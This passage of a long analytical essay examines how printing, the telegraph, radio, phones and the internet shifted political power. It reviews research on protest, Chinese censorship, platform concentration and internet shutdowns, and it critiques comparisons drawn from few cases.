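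Farrell and Newman found that the United States used the internet to watch other countries but did not cut them off from it. About 97% of intercontinental traffic went through some 300 cables, and people worldwide kept their messages with American companies. Under the PRISM program, the National Security Agency could compel those companies to hand over foreigners' data, and it also collected traffic directly from the cables. But no American agency had clear authority to order companies to disconnect another country, and several presidents thought an open internet served American interests.

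Farrell and Newman also repeat an estimate that 70% of the world's web traffic passes through Amazon's data centers in northern Virginia. This estimate deserves little trust because it comes from a 2016 magazine article whose headline is about all the traffic in one Virginia county, not just Amazon's.

The United States has become more willing to cut others off since then. In 2019 it restricted American sales to the Chinese company Huawei, and Google stopped providing its apps for new Huawei phones. Huawei's sales outside China collapsed. In May 2025 the Associated Press reported that the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court had lost his Microsoft email account after the United States imposed sanctions on him. Microsoft said it had never suspended service to the court. The report still made European governments more worried about their dependence on American software.

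This kind of power can weaken with use. Huawei responded by developing its own operating system, and China had already kept out most of the American platforms and built its own. Smaller countries would find that harder. A Lawfare article on Farrell and Newman's work describes the influence of network structure as conditional, and Farrell and Newman's own comparison of SWIFT with the American internet companies supports this. Both were hubs, but for years the United States used only SWIFT to cut others off, because different laws and policies applied to each.

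### What stayed open

Email is the best evidence that concentration was not inevitable. Willison (2024) quotes the software developer Tim Bray, who credits email's survival into its sixth decade to the fact that nobody owns it. Google and Microsoft run a large share of the world's mailboxes, but their customers can still write to people who use other providers. Spam filters at the big providers often reject messages from small, unfamiliar servers, though, which pushes people toward large hosts.

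The web is still open in that anyone can register an address and publish a page that any browser can display. In *Endgame for the Open Web*, Dash (2026) fears that this openness may end soon. The right to publish is worth less if readers stop visiting websites, even if the rules stay the same.

Dominant platforms have also lost their positions. Facebook overtook MySpace, and phones from Apple and Android manufacturers replaced those of Nokia and BlackBerry. In November 2025 a federal judge rejected the government's claim that Meta had a monopoly in personal social networking, largely because TikTok and YouTube now competed for the same users' time. The government has appealed. These changes are good evidence that network effects don't protect a company forever, but they mostly moved power from one large company to another. Some markets have also changed faster than others. TikTok became a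 serious rival to Facebook within a few years, while no new mobile operating system has seriously challenged Apple's and Google's since the early 2010s.

In *Enshittification, Despotification, and the Open Internet*, the journalist Mike Masnick (2026) argues that a system's architecture determines who will want to capture it. In his account, once anyone could publish for almost nothing, readers' attention became scarce and therefore worth selling. Selling it to advertisers required data about users, and collecting that data gave companies a reason to control what people saw. When users could no longer leave without losing touch with their friends, companies could make the service worse and more profitable, a process the writer Cory Doctorow calls "enshittification". Governments could then pressure the same few companies to control speech.

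The comparison between email and Facebook supports his argument, since Google has much less power over a Gmail user's contacts than Meta has over a Facebook user's. But the argument is hard to test, because he says Facebook was already centralized in 2011 and that the incentives needed time to work, which could explain almost any delay. The platforms also grew on top of the internet even though its architecture was highly decentralized.

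Masnick proposes building social networks on shared protocols, so that users can change providers and keep their contacts and posts. Mastodon, a network of thousands of independently run servers, already works partly this way. Bluesky, whose board Masnick sits on, uses another protocol and has had more than 44 million sign-ups, according to The UnPopulist's *How the Internet Became a Tool for Domination and Control Instead of Liberation*, a later version of his essay. That figure includes people who have since stopped using it. Masnick acknowledges that Doctorow does not think Bluesky is immune to the same decay. Nearly all Bluesky users still keep their accounts on the company's servers, so their freedom to leave will protect them only if other providers can afford to host them.

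## The internet and mobile phones in protest, censorship and surveillance

The first ten people to join a protest take a much greater risk than the ten-thousandth. Many people who dislike their government stay home because they don't know how many others feel the same way, or where and when those others will meet. With a phone or a social network, they can find out within minutes. Iranians could learn from Khomeini's cassettes why they should oppose the shah, but not that the police had just closed one street and the crowd had moved to another.

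Phones also leave records that the police can use, for example to find out which handsets were near a square at noon. In January 2014 people near clashes in Kyiv received a text message telling them they were registered as participants in a mass disturbance. Calls and posts travel through masts and cables whose owners need government licences, so a government can order the owners to switch off this equipment.

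### Mobile phones and protest in Africa

Between 1998 and 2012 mobile coverage spread across Africa, often to places with hardly any landlines. In *Liberation Technology*, Manacorda and Tesei (2019) tested whether protests followed. They divided the continent into squares about 55 kilometers wide and compared squares within the same country, using three databases of protests reported in the news. Phone companies may favor busy places, where protests are common anyway, so the researchers used lightning as an instrument for coverage. Coverage spread more slowly in areas with more lightning, which damages the equipment.

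Mobile phones had no effect on protests on average, or when the economy was doing well, but they increased protests in downturns. When a country's growth rate fell by 4 percentage points, protests rose by 8 to 23% more in areas with full mobile coverage than in areas with none, depending on the database.

Lightning had no relationship to protests in the years before phones arrived, which suggests that storms were not causing protests in other ways, such as by ruining crops or cutting off electricity. Reporters may also hear about more protests in places where witnesses have phones, so Manacorda and Tesei used a survey that asked Africans whether they had protested. They found a similar pattern.

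The survey also suggests why small changes can produce large crowds. When the share of fellow citizens who protested was 10 percentage points higher, each person was about 6.5 points more likely to protest. Suppose a price rise brings out 1% of a city. If the same response applies at every step, those protesters bring out another 0.65%, who bring out another 0.42%, and so on. The total is 1% ÷ (1 − 0.65), or about 2.9%. The true total may be smaller, because people in the same place often have the same grievances and might have come out anyway. People with phones appeared to respond more strongly both to a bad economy and to other people's protests. *Liberation Technology*, published in Microeconomic Insights, attributes about half of the phones' effect to better information and half to better coordination.

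Most of this coverage was 2G, which allowed calls, texts and very basic internet access. The effects were larger in nondemocratic countries and where the state controlled the press. Manacorda and Tesei think governments allowed the networks anyway because they expected the economic and political benefits to outweigh the risk of unrest.

### VK and the Russian protests of 2011

Pavel Durov launched VKontakte, or VK, in October 2006, the year he graduated from Saint Petersburg State University. He invited students through a university forum and approved each account himself. These first members had friends and relatives at home, which gave VK a head start in the cities they came from. It was partly luck which cities had sent students to the university in those years. *Social Media and Protest Participation* (Enikolopov, Makarin and Petrova, 2020) uses this variation as an instrument for VK's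 spread. It compares 625 cities, adjusting for how many students each had sent a few years earlier and later.

In December 2011 Russians protested in dozens of cities against fraud in a parliamentary election. Enikolopov and colleagues estimated that a 10% increase in a city's users of the social network VK raised the chance of a protest there by about 4.6 percentage points and the number of protesters by 19%.

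Three years later they published a correction, *Online Corrigendum to “Social Media and Protest Participation”* (2023). They had used wrong coordinates for 58 cities, so the distances from those cities to Moscow and St Petersburg were wrong. With the right distances, the instrument barely predicted VK use, and the estimates became meaningless. Enikolopov and colleagues consider this a technical problem, because the two distances are almost perfectly correlated. They prefer a version with driving distances, in which 10% more users raise the chance of a protest by about 4.3 percentage points and the number of protesters by about 18%.

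Together, the two distances show whether a city is closer to St Petersburg than to Moscow. In the corrected data, cities relatively close to St Petersburg had many more VK users, so some of what looked like luck may have been geography. Even in the preferred version, the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.6 to 11.6 points, and the estimate is about eight times the simple correlation, a gap like those Lal and colleagues found in other political research. The direction of the effect is more certain than its size. Cities that had sent more students in Durov's years had more protests whichever distances the researchers used, and in the original study VK use did not predict where people had protested before VK existed.

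VK seems to have helped people organize more than it turned them against the government. Cities with more VK users voted more heavily for the government, though this result was less certain after the correction. Weeks before the election, people in those cities were less likely to say they were ready to protest. In larger cities, protests were rarer where users were split between VK and Facebook. Both networks carried news of the fraud, so the split should matter only if people needed to be on the same network to arrange a protest. VK also made no visible difference until about a quarter of a city's population used it.

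In cities with protests, only about 0.4% of residents took part, and Vladimir Putin won the presidency again three months later. The government then gained more control over VK. Durov said in 2014 that he had refused to give the security service data about the organizers of protests in Ukraine. He lost his job that April, and companies with close ties to the Kremlin now control VK. In 2025 the Russian government began requiring sellers to install Max, a messaging app developed by VK, on new phones.

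### Mobile broadband and confidence in government

Calls and texts mostly help people who already want to protest. Faster connections can also change what people think of their government. *3G Internet and Confidence in Government* (Guriev, Melnikov and Zhuravskaya, 2019) studied the spread of 3G, the first mobile networks fast enough for ordinary browsing and video. It compared regions of the same country that got 3G at different times, using surveys of about 840,000 people in 116 countries between 2008 and 2017. In the average region, 39% of people gained access over the decade. This lowered confidence in the national government by 2.5 percentage points, from an average of 51%. The arrival of 2G had no such effect, so better phone service alone doesn't explain the fall.

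Where governments censored the internet, 3G had no effect on approval of the government, even though it brought more people online there too. Where they controlled the press and television but not the internet, the effect was larger than average. We would expect this if people were reading things online that their newspapers had left out. However, governments that censor the internet may also make people afraid to criticize them to a pollster, which would hide some of the lost confidence.

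At least some of what people learned was true. Guriev and colleagues used an index of corruption based on how much space country reports gave to actual incidents. In regions with full 3G coverage, a typical increase in the index reduced the share of people who thought their government was clean by 2.9 points. In regions without 3G, the share fell by a statistically insignificant 0.4 points. In the eight least corrupt countries, including Denmark, Japan and Switzerland, approval rose when 3G arrived.

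In European elections, the spread of 3G reduced governing parties' vote share by 4.7 percentage points in the average region. Right-wing populists gained 4.6 points and left-wing populists 3.6, while other opposition parties gained nothing. Better information about corruption cannot fully explain these shifts, because it should have helped the other opposition parties too.

### What Chinese censors delete

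China has the largest system of internet censorship. King, Pan and Roberts (2013) studied what it removed in *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression*. In the first half of 2011, their software downloaded posts from 1,382 Chinese websites soon after they appeared, then checked repeatedly which had been deleted. This worked because the censors, mostly employees of the websites, read posts by hand and needed time to find the ones to delete. Websites that censored too little risked fines or closure.

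Chinese censors were no more likely to delete posts that attacked the government, even viciously, than other posts. They concentrated on events that might bring people onto the streets, and deleted posts about those events whether or not the writer supported the government. When police arrested the artist Ai Weiwei in April 2011, for example, posts about him surged and so did deletions, according to Harvard Magazine's *Harvard team probes Chinese censorship of social media*.

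A government has good reason to leave complaints online. A post about a corrupt mayor gives Beijing information that the mayor would hide, much as telegrams from his subjects told the Ottoman sultan about his governors. In *Why Does China Allow Freer Social Media?* (2017), the economists Bei Qin, David Strömberg and Yanhui Wu examined 13.2 billion posts from Weibo, a Chinese service similar to Twitter. They found that posts about protests helped predict specific protests, and accusations of corruption helped predict which officials were later charged.

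But they also found millions of posts about protests still online, so the censors did not remove everything that might help people organize. Other scholars dispute that criticism is safe. *Dilemma of Criticism* cites research which found that the Communist Party tends to ban news that directly threatens its legitimacy. The evidence on deletions is also from 2011, before Xi Jinping came to power. Police may still contact critics whose posts stay up. In 2013 China's highest court ruled that people could go to prison for a false and defamatory post if others shared it 500 times.

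The Chinese government also writes its own posts. In 2014 a blogger released emails from the propaganda office of Zhanggong, a district of about 470,000 people in southeastern China. In *How the Chinese Government Fabricates Social Media Posts for Strategic Distraction*, King, Pan and Roberts (2017) extracted from these emails nearly 44,000 posts that government workers had written while pretending to be ordinary citizens. Almost none of the posts argued with critics, although most observers had assumed that such workers did. Most praised China, celebrated the Party's history or offered inspiring slogans, and they often came in coordinated bursts. King and colleagues think the aim was to distract people from subjects that might lead to protests.

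They estimate that the government fabricates about 448 million posts a year, but this number is uncertain. Scaling up the posts in the emails in proportion to population would give about 70 million a year, so the estimate depends heavily on how one extrapolates from a single district. The finding about the posts' content is more reliable, although other districts may have given their workers different instructions.

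### Inconvenience and the demand for news

Many Chinese people could get around the censorship if they tried. A virtual private network (VPN) lets them reach blocked websites by sending their traffic through a computer abroad. In *Censored* (2018), Margaret Roberts argues that the system works mainly by making information slow, expensive or annoying to reach, and by burying it under other material. She compares the inconvenience to a tax. Someone who badly wants to read about a massacre will put up with it, but someone who is mildly curious will read something else. The government can then save its threats for journalists and activists, and most people may not notice that anything is missing.

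Censorship works less well when a government suddenly blocks something people already use. China blocked Instagram in September 2014, during protests in Hong Kong. *How Sudden Censorship Can Increase Access to Information* (Hobbs and Roberts, 2018) found that the block led millions of people to get VPNs. Many of them had shown no interest in politics, but went on to join Twitter and Facebook and read blocked Wikipedia pages about Chinese politics.

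In *The Impact of Media Censorship* (2019), Yuyu Chen and David Yang tested how much people wanted censored information. They gave free VPN access to university students in Beijing and followed about 1,800 students, including a comparison group, for 18 months. Nearly half of those offered access never used it, and almost none of the rest spent time on blocked foreign news sites.

Chen and Yang also temporarily encouraged some students to read foreign news, for example with paid quizzes whose answers were in the Chinese edition of the *New York Times*. These students kept reading foreign news after the payments stopped. They learned more about censored events, trusted the government less and became more pessimistic about China's economy. But they told their roommates only a little of what they learned. Chen and Yang conclude that the government could survive a large increase in uncensored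 internet access.

The experiment is unusually strong evidence on whether access changes people's views, because the researchers assigned students at random. It is weaker evidence on the effects of ending censorship altogether, because a student with a VPN can read a foreign newspaper, but her friends still can't discuss it openly on Chinese websites. Students at Beijing universities also had more to lose from trouble with the authorities than most people.

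### Why the internet can delay protests and then spread them

*The Internet and Political Protest in Autocracies* (2019), by Nils Weidmann and Espen Geelmuyden Rød, helps to reconcile these results. It combines reports of protests with estimates of internet use for individual cities in more than 60 autocracies. Cities with more internet use had fewer new protests, but once a protest had begun, it was more likely to continue and to spread to other cities if people there were online.

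Weidmann and Rød attribute this to who controls the network and how quickly events move. In quiet times, a government can use the internet to watch activists, remove calls to protest and publish its own version of events. When a crowd is already in the street, news travels faster than officials can respond. Internet access did not spread at random, and governments that felt secure may have expanded it faster, which would make the calming effect look larger than it is. But the Russian evidence fits the same pattern. In cities with many VK users, people were less ready to protest before the election and more likely to do so after the fraud gave them a reason. In Africa, phones affected protest only when the economy did badly.

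Timing cannot explain everything, because Guriev and colleagues found that 3G gradually lowered confidence in governments without any single crisis to trigger the decline. They found this effect only where the internet was uncensored. China built its controls while most of its people were still offline, and it had local substitutes for the services it blocked, so relatively few users felt a loss. Governments without such a system have to block foreign services that people already depend on, which even people with no interest in politics will notice.

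### Shutdowns

Turning the network off is the crudest response. Access Now, which campaigns against shutdowns, counted at least 296 in 54 countries in 2024, more than in any earlier year. Myanmar had 85 and India 84. The count includes blocks on single services such as WhatsApp as well as full blackouts. It is a poor measure of how many people lost access, partly because one state or district may account for many of a country's cases.

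Egypt carried out one of the first nationwide internet shutdowns. Protests against President Hosni Mubarak began on January 25, 2011, and just after midnight on January 28 the government ordered internet providers to disconnect. Mobile phones stopped working too. That day's crowds were the largest yet and overwhelmed the police. The political scientist Navid Hassanpour argued that the shutdown spread the protests to more parts of Cairo, because people who could no longer follow events at home went out to see for themselves. But January 28 was a Friday, and organizers had already called for mass protests after prayers, so the crowds might have grown anyway. The government restored the internet after five days.

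In September 2025 Nepal blocked 26 services, including Facebook and YouTube, because they had not registered with the government. Young people were already angry about corruption, and thousands protested in Kathmandu on September 8. Police killed 19 people that day. The government lifted the ban that night, but the prime minister resigned the next day as protesters burned the parliament building.

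Iran's government was better prepared and much more violent. On December 28, 2025, shopkeepers in Tehran went on strike over the collapse of the currency, and protests spread across the country. On January 8, 2026, the government cut off nearly all internet access and disrupted phone calls. Security forces killed thousands of people, most of them that night and the next. The government put the death toll at about 3,100, but human rights groups put it much higher. Some Iranians had smuggled in terminals for Starlink, a satellite internet service that doesn't need Iranian cables, but the authorities jammed the signals and searched for the dishes.

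The large protests soon stopped. The killings alone could explain that, so the shutdown's contribution is unclear, though it certainly slowed the spread of videos of what had happened. Iran had spent more than a decade building a domestic network meant to keep banks and official services running without foreign connections. The network makes a long shutdown less disruptive for the state, though many private businesses still lose their customers.

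### Egypt after Mubarak

Mubarak resigned on February 11, 2011, after 18 days of protest, and a council of generals took over. The crowds clearly had some power. According to Enikolopov and colleagues, a study by Daron Acemoglu, Tarek Hassan and Ahmed Tahoun found that protests in Cairo's Tahrir Square lowered the stock returns of politically connected firms. Twitter activity preceded the protests but had no separate effect on those returns. Investors seem to have thought that people in the square could cost insiders money, and to have largely ignored tweets.

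The activists who had used Facebook to bring people to the square had no national party with branches and candidates. The Muslim Brotherhood, an Islamist movement founded in 1928, had members and charities throughout the country. Its party won the most seats in parliament, and in June 2012 its candidate, Mohamed Morsi, won the presidency with just under 52% of the vote. A year later, enormous crowds demanded that he leave office. The army, led by Abdel Fattah el-Sisi, removed him on July 3, 2013, and in August the security forces killed more than 800 people while breaking up a sit-in by his supporters. Sisi became president in 2014 and still holds the office.

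In *Twitter and Tear Gas* (2017), the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci argues that online tools let movements skip work that used to make them stronger. The organizers of the 1963 March on Washington spent months arranging buses, food and speakers, and drew on organizations with years of practice in making decisions together. A movement that fills a square within days may have no accepted way to choose leaders or negotiate. This fits the young activists in Egypt, but the Muslim Brotherhood had the leaders and discipline to win an election, and the army still removed it from power.

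Under Sisi, Egypt's government blocked hundreds of websites and arrested people for what they wrote on Facebook. A 2018 law lets the media regulator treat any personal account with at least 5,000 followers as a news outlet and block it for publishing false news.

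## The conditions that decided the outcomes

Egypt looked very different in 2014 than in the weeks after Mubarak fell. Many other cases also look different over a longer period, so the table gives a period for each. The last column rates the evidence that the technology contributed to the change.

| Technology and place | Period | Who lost power | Who gained it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Printing, Holy Roman Empire | 1517–1555 | Pope and Catholic clergy | Princes and city councils | Good on direction, poor on size |
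| Printing, Ottoman Empire | 1490s–1727 | Nobody, as far as we know | Sultans and scholars kept what they had | Weak, since the ban is disputed |
| Printing, Italy under the Index | 1547–1600 | Printers and authors of suspect books | Church censors, rival printers | Fairly good |
| Printing, England after licensing | 1695–1760 | Licensers, Stationers' Company | Printers, provincial publishers, party politicians | Good records, no comparison group |
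| Telegraph, British India | 1857–1947 | Rebels at first, Britain later | Britain and Reuters at first, nationalists later | Weak |
| Telegraph, United States | 1844–1881 | Small telegraph firms, newspapers outside the Associated Press | Western Union, Associated Press members | Strong on markets, weak on elections |
| Radio, United States | 1920–1940 | Nonprofit and independent stations | NBC, CBS and advertisers | Strong on who controlled stations |
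| Radio, Germany | 1929–1945 | The Nazis until 1933, their opponents afterwards | Whoever ran the government | Good on direction |
| Foreign radio, occupied Italy | 1943–1945 | German army, Mussolini's government | Partisans and the Allies | Fairly good |
| Cassettes, Iran | 1977–1979 | The shah | Khomeini and his allies | Weak, no comparison group |
| Internet, mainly United States | 1995–2026 | Editors and broadcasters, then small online firms | New writers, then a few platforms | Strong on market shares |
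| Internet, China | 2011–2026 | People trying to organize protests | Central government | Good on censorship, weaker on its effects |
| Phones and social media, Egypt | 2011–2014 | Mubarak, then the elected president | Muslim Brotherhood, then the army | Weak |

England after 1695 is the clearest case of lasting decentralization, because printers no longer needed permission and nobody took over the licensers' job. The Reformation replaced one religious authority with many, but each prince gained control over his own subjects' church. In most of the other cases, one organized group took power from another. The conditions that let more people publish often differed from those that decided who ruled afterwards.

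### Entry cost and copying

Two months after the United States dropped atomic bombs on Japan, the writer George Orwell argued in *You and the Atom Bomb* that despotism tends to follow when the most important weapons are costly or hard to make, whereas cheap and simple weapons give ordinary people a chance. Workshops almost anywhere could make a musket, for example, but only a few industrial states could build bombers. Orwell expected exceptions, but his reasoning about weapons could also apply to presses and transmitters.

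In some of the cases, the cost of publishing helps explain who gained power. Iranians could copy Khomeini's recorded sermons for the price of a blank tape, while few besides governments and large firms could afford powerful radio transmitters. England's stamp duty of 1712 is a useful test because it raised the cost of a newspaper without changing the printing technology, and *The Spectator* closed within months.

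The cost of entry did not reliably predict who ended up with power. Printing equipment cost years of a skilled worker's wages, yet printing helped break the pope's hold on much of Germany. American teenagers could build radio transmitters in 1912, but two companies dominated broadcasting by 1938. Almost anyone can put up a web page today, but most people won't find it except through Google.

Orwell added that a simple weapon helps the weak only as long as nothing can counter it. Governments countered the press with measures such as licences, taxes and raids. His rule works better if we ask how hard it is to use a tool despite the government's response, but the difficulty depends on the government as much as on the tool.

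Easy copying is harder to counter when messages don't have to pass through a chokepoint. Any printer with a copy of Luther's latest pamphlet could set it in type again, and any Iranian with two recorders could duplicate a sermon. A telegram, by contrast, had to go through a company's office, and the company could refuse it or keep a copy.

Whether a threatened ruler controls a chokepoint matters more than whether one exists. The BBC broadcast to occupied Italy from a few transmitters, but the German army could not reach them. It could only jam the signal and punish listeners.

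Governments can also make up for the lack of a chokepoint by frightening many people at once. Fear of punishment made printers in Venice and website operators in China do much of the censoring themselves. Censorship takes more money and effort when copying has no chokepoint, but a rich and determined government may be willing to provide both.

### Rival jurisdictions and the rulers' allies

The Canadian economic historian Harold Innis thought political division had helped printing from the start. In *The Bias of Communication* (1949), he argued that control was harder to evade in centralized France than in Germany, with its many separate governments. When France cracked down on heretical books in the sixteenth century, some printers moved to Switzerland and the Netherlands and had their books smuggled back. France was encouraging paper exports, so it helped supply the printers it had driven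 out.

Luther benefited in the same way from the border between Wittenberg and Leipzig. Khomeini recorded his sermons in Iraq and later near Paris, where the shah could not arrest him. In all these cases the producer was safe abroad and the audience at home wanted what he produced. Such demand is not guaranteed. For example, most of the Beijing students who got free access to foreign news sites ignored them.

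Political borders protect publishers only while the government hosting them is willing to defy the one that wants to silence them. Venice ignored most of the pope's complaints about its printers until 1547, when it needed him as an ally. Printing can also spread without rival jurisdictions, as it did to the English provinces after 1695 under a single Parliament.

Innis also theorized more broadly that the physical form of a medium influences the kind of government that develops around it. Heavy, durable materials such as clay and stone preserve knowledge over time and favor decentralized institutions. Light ones such as papyrus and paper make large areas easier to administer and favor centralization. He thought radio favored centralization too, but that the telegraph had weakened capital cities by letting provincial newspapers compete with newspapers in the capitals.

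Innis was right about radio in the 1930s, but only half right about the telegraph. American papers outside Washington did get the news sooner, but they got it through the Associated Press, whose members could usually shut out local rivals. By his theory, printing on light paper should have favored large empires, yet he wrote that it helped divide Europe into nations with their own languages. Weight and durability also can't explain why control of email stayed dispersed and control of internet search did not, because both consist of the same electronic signals. *Ubiquitous Media and Monopolies of Knowledge* (Comor 2017) points out that Innis was describing tendencies and warned against using them to make predictions. That is a fair defense, but it means the theory explains little about why these cases differ.

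A ruler's allies seem to have mattered more than the physical properties of the medium, such as the weight of paper. The Ottomans allowed printing in Turkish only after sultans had come to rely less on religious scholars. German princes stood to gain church property if the clergy lost power. In England, neither party had much reason to keep a press licensing system that the other might control.

American politicians had reasons to protect the incumbents. Western Union gave them free telegrams, and radio licensing, if Hazlett is right, gave them influence over broadcasters.

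The weakness of this explanation is that nobody has measured how much rulers depended on others, in the Ottoman Empire or elsewhere. Cappelen and Hariri's findings suggest that in Germany the princes' strength may have mattered more than their freedom from the Church.

### Messages between people

In *Technologies of Freedom* (1983), the American political scientist Ithiel de Sola Pool wrote about how cable television, satellites and computers would affect free speech. His main claim, according to the Kirkus review of the book, was that electronic technology favors freedom. Pool never worked out a full theory of why, but his colleague W. Russell Neuman tried to reconstruct one. Mass media carry messages "vertically", from politicians and journalists down to everyone else. According to Neuman's *The Future of the Mass Audience* (1991), Pool thought the new networks would let people communicate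 "horizontally", with one another, as they had before mass newspapers and broadcasting.

There is good evidence that being able to communicate with each other helps people protest. Phones increased protest in Africa during economic downturns, and American towns were more likely to join the crusade against saloons when towns linked to them by rail or telegraph had already protested. In British India, Reuters sent news out from London and served the Empire, while cheap telegrams between Indian towns also served the nationalists.

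Pool did not think freedom was inevitable. American law left printers mostly free, required telephone companies to carry everyone's messages, and licensed broadcasters. As all three kinds of communication moved onto the same wires, he feared that the government would extend its control of broadcasting to the rest. Brookings' *Technologies of Freedom Revisited* quotes his conclusion that liberty would survive if courts took the First Amendment seriously. Technology Liberation Front's *Ithiel de Sola Pool's "Technologies of Freedom" Turns 30* (2013) reprints a passage in which he worries about the urge within democracies to regulate evils.

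The law professor Glen Robinson, in *Book Review* (1984), doubted Pool's warning that broadcasting rules could spread to other media. He pointed out that newspapers and radio stations had often shared owners for fifty years without those rules spreading to newspapers. The Supreme Court had also strengthened the press's protection during the decades when television was growing. Robinson's doubts have held up fairly well in the United States, where the Court struck down the indecency rules for the internet in 1997. Private companies turned out to be a larger obstacle to Pool's hopes than government rules.

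Neuman had expected something like this. He thought that producing and promoting material would remain much cheaper per person for a large audience, and that most people were too inattentive to seek out anything else. He was less accurate about censorship. He thought the growing volume of messages and the ease of encryption would make it increasingly hard to restrict communication between citizens. China used an easier method than stopping citizens from talking. It let them complain but deleted posts that might cause crowds to gather.

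Messages that people send one another can also help those who monitor them. In *The Control Revolution*, Beniger (1986) argued that control always requires information to flow back to whoever is in charge. He traced modern communications to the steam age, when goods and trains began to move faster than people could manage. Early American railroads often had a single track, and some avoided collisions by switching the direction of all their trains each day. Railroads later gave conductors synchronized watches, exact timetables and standard instructions for delays. Beniger thought that telegraphs and bureaucracies restored control across the economy in a similar way, but put more of it at the center.

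Beniger's account fits Western Union and the American government's growing control over its distant offices. But he also claimed that a society's ability to maintain control is directly proportional to the development of its information technology. The shah had far better technology in 1978 than his father ever had, and he lost control of Iran within months. Beniger could reply that control passed to Khomeini, who soon had the same television network. That would make his theory a claim about how much control there is, which does not help us predict who will have it.

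### Scale, interconnection and Wu's cycle

Tim Wu argues in *The Master Switch* (2010) that information industries go through a cycle. A new technology attracts hobbyists and small firms, but customers want something more reliable, and a powerful businessman brings the industry under the control of one or a few companies, often with the government's help. The industry stays closed until a newer technology or government action opens it again.

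American radio fits this very well. The telegraph fits too, since dozens of companies gave way to Western Union. Printing does not fit, because the Stationers controlled the English book trade for most of the period from 1557 to 1695, and after a lapsed law opened the trade, no single company regained control.

Economies of scale probably explain the difference. Telegraph companies, radio networks and search engines could offer better service as they grew, but a reader gained nothing if his friends bought from the same printer. Where size brings such advantages, a technology that starts open is unlikely to stay open unless something forces the large firms to connect with the small ones.

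Wu's own evidence on telephones suggests that even this is less regular than a cycle. After the first Bell telephone patents expired in 1894, independent companies opened in places Bell had neglected. By 1907 the independents had slightly more than half of America's telephones. They still had about 45% in 1913, when Bell promised the government that it would connect them to its long-distance lines. Decherney, Ensmenger and Yoo reviewed the history in *Are Those Who Ignore History Doomed to Repeat It?* and called Wu's cycle "just one of many possible cycles".

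The independent telephone companies did well for so long because people mostly called their neighbors. Two of the companies reported that 97% or 98% of calls were local. In Muncie, Indiana, Bell's customers could call New York and Boston, while the independent's customers could call towns ten and twenty miles away. The independents could have matched the size of Bell's network by connecting with one another. But many of the more businesslike companies hoped to become monopolists themselves and opposed any law that would make them connect. Bell eventually regained its monopoly.

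Interconnection has worked better where everyone had to accept it, as with email and the free exchange of newspapers under the American postal law of 1792. According to Columbia Journalism Review's *What 19th-Century Media Can Teach Us About the Future*, the United States had 37 newspapers at the end of the Revolutionary War and more than 20,000 by 1900, over half of the world's total. Population growth, new machinery and a free press also contributed, so the postal law's share of that growth is unknown.

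Concentration can happen without economies of scale. A royal charter gave the Stationers their monopoly, and the British government gave the BBC its position. Users may also prefer a closed system because it is safer. The American Prospect (2011) describes the legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain's argument that open computers attract viruses, which push people toward devices that one company controls, such as the iPhone.

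### Organization and crises

Some of the most useful comparisons are between groups that had the same technology in the same country, because the technology can't explain why one did better than the other. Iran's clergy did better than its secular writers, German princes did better than the peasants, and Egypt's Muslim Brotherhood did better than the young activists who had filled Tahrir Square. The winners already had an organization, such as a network of mosques or a prince's army.

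Organization helps to explain who wins, but it is easy to decide afterwards that the winners must have been better organized. The Brotherhood was well organized in 2013, and the army still removed it. In Nepal, young protesters without a party of their own forced out a prime minister in two days. Organization also doesn't necessarily spread power, because an organization that uses a new medium to defeat a government may keep the power for itself, as Khomeini's did.

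Control of a medium during a crisis matters most when the medium is run from a center that one side can take over. German radio is the best example, since its effect on the Nazi vote reversed once Hitler's government controlled the programs. German printing in 1517 had no center, so nobody could have taken it over in the same way.

Controlling the communication system does not guarantee victory, though. The Weimar government controlled the radio, and Mubarak could switch off the internet, but both lost power. The Austrian Nazis seized the radio studio in Vienna, but their coup failed. Iran's government survived in January 2026, but it used mass killing as well as an internet shutdown.

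### Thirteen cases and 256 combinations

The eight conditions are low entry cost, copying that can't be blocked at a single point, rival jurisdictions, rulers who don't depend on the incumbents, messages between people, weak economies of scale or enforced interconnection, capable organizations, and a system that the existing rulers don't control in a crisis. If each condition is either present or absent, there are 256 possible combinations.

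Researchers use qualitative comparative analysis (QCA) for such problems, treating each case as a combination of conditions. *QCA for Field Research* (2025) recommends it for about 10 to 50 cases, often too many to compare in one's head and too few for ordinary statistics. But 13 cases can fill at most 13 of the 256 combinations. Schneider and Wagemann call combinations without enough cases "logical remainders".

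At least 243 combinations of conditions have no cases, and nobody knows whether power would spread or concentrate in each of them. If each could go either way, 2²⁴³ rules, about 1 followed by 73 zeros, would fit all the cases we have. Most of these rules would be absurd, but several would be sensible.

Germany had rival jurisdictions and rulers who could do without the Catholic clergy. The Ottoman Empire had neither, so we can't determine which condition mattered by comparing printing in these two places alone. Adding Venice and England makes the rulers' allies look more important than rival jurisdictions. Venice was surrounded by rival states but enforced the pope's bans once it needed his help, and England loosened its control of printing under a single Parliament whose parties did not want to keep the licensers. But these places also differed in wealth, literacy and religion, any of which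 could explain the outcomes.

An MIT OpenCourseWare lecture illustrates the usual reasoning with four sick students who had eaten different lunches. Coleslaw was the only food they had in common, so it was probably to blame. This reasoning works if they all had the same illness with a single cause. Lieberson, in *Small N's and big conclusions*, explains that such comparisons must assume that causes work every time, that there are no measurement errors, that there is only one cause, and that causes don't influence one another's effects. At least the last two assumptions are false for the history of information technology. For example, control during a crisis matters much more if the medium has a chokepoint.

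It is also a mistake to assume that a cause works every time, because a single exception then looks decisive. Sekhon's *Quality Meets Quantity* criticizes traditional case comparisons for considering only causes of this kind. Suppose a condition raises power's chance of spreading from 20% to 60%. In four cases with that condition, the chance that power fails to spread at least once is 1 − 0.6⁴, or 87%. We should expect counterexamples even to a true explanation, so the ones above are evidence against a condition but don't refute it.

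Another problem is that people remember cases such as Luther's pamphlets and Khomeini's tapes because of what happened next, while few study the banned preachers whose recordings changed nothing. This makes it hard to follow the MIT lecture's "golden rule" of not choosing cases by their outcome. A fair sample would include those preachers, as well as technologies with smaller political effects, such as the fax machine. It would probably make all eight conditions look less powerful.

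The cases also influenced one another. The Allies divided up West German broadcasting because they had seen how Hitler used a centralized network. Members of Congress who debated radio in 1927 had the newspaper business in mind. The thirteen cases therefore provide less evidence than thirteen independent ones would.

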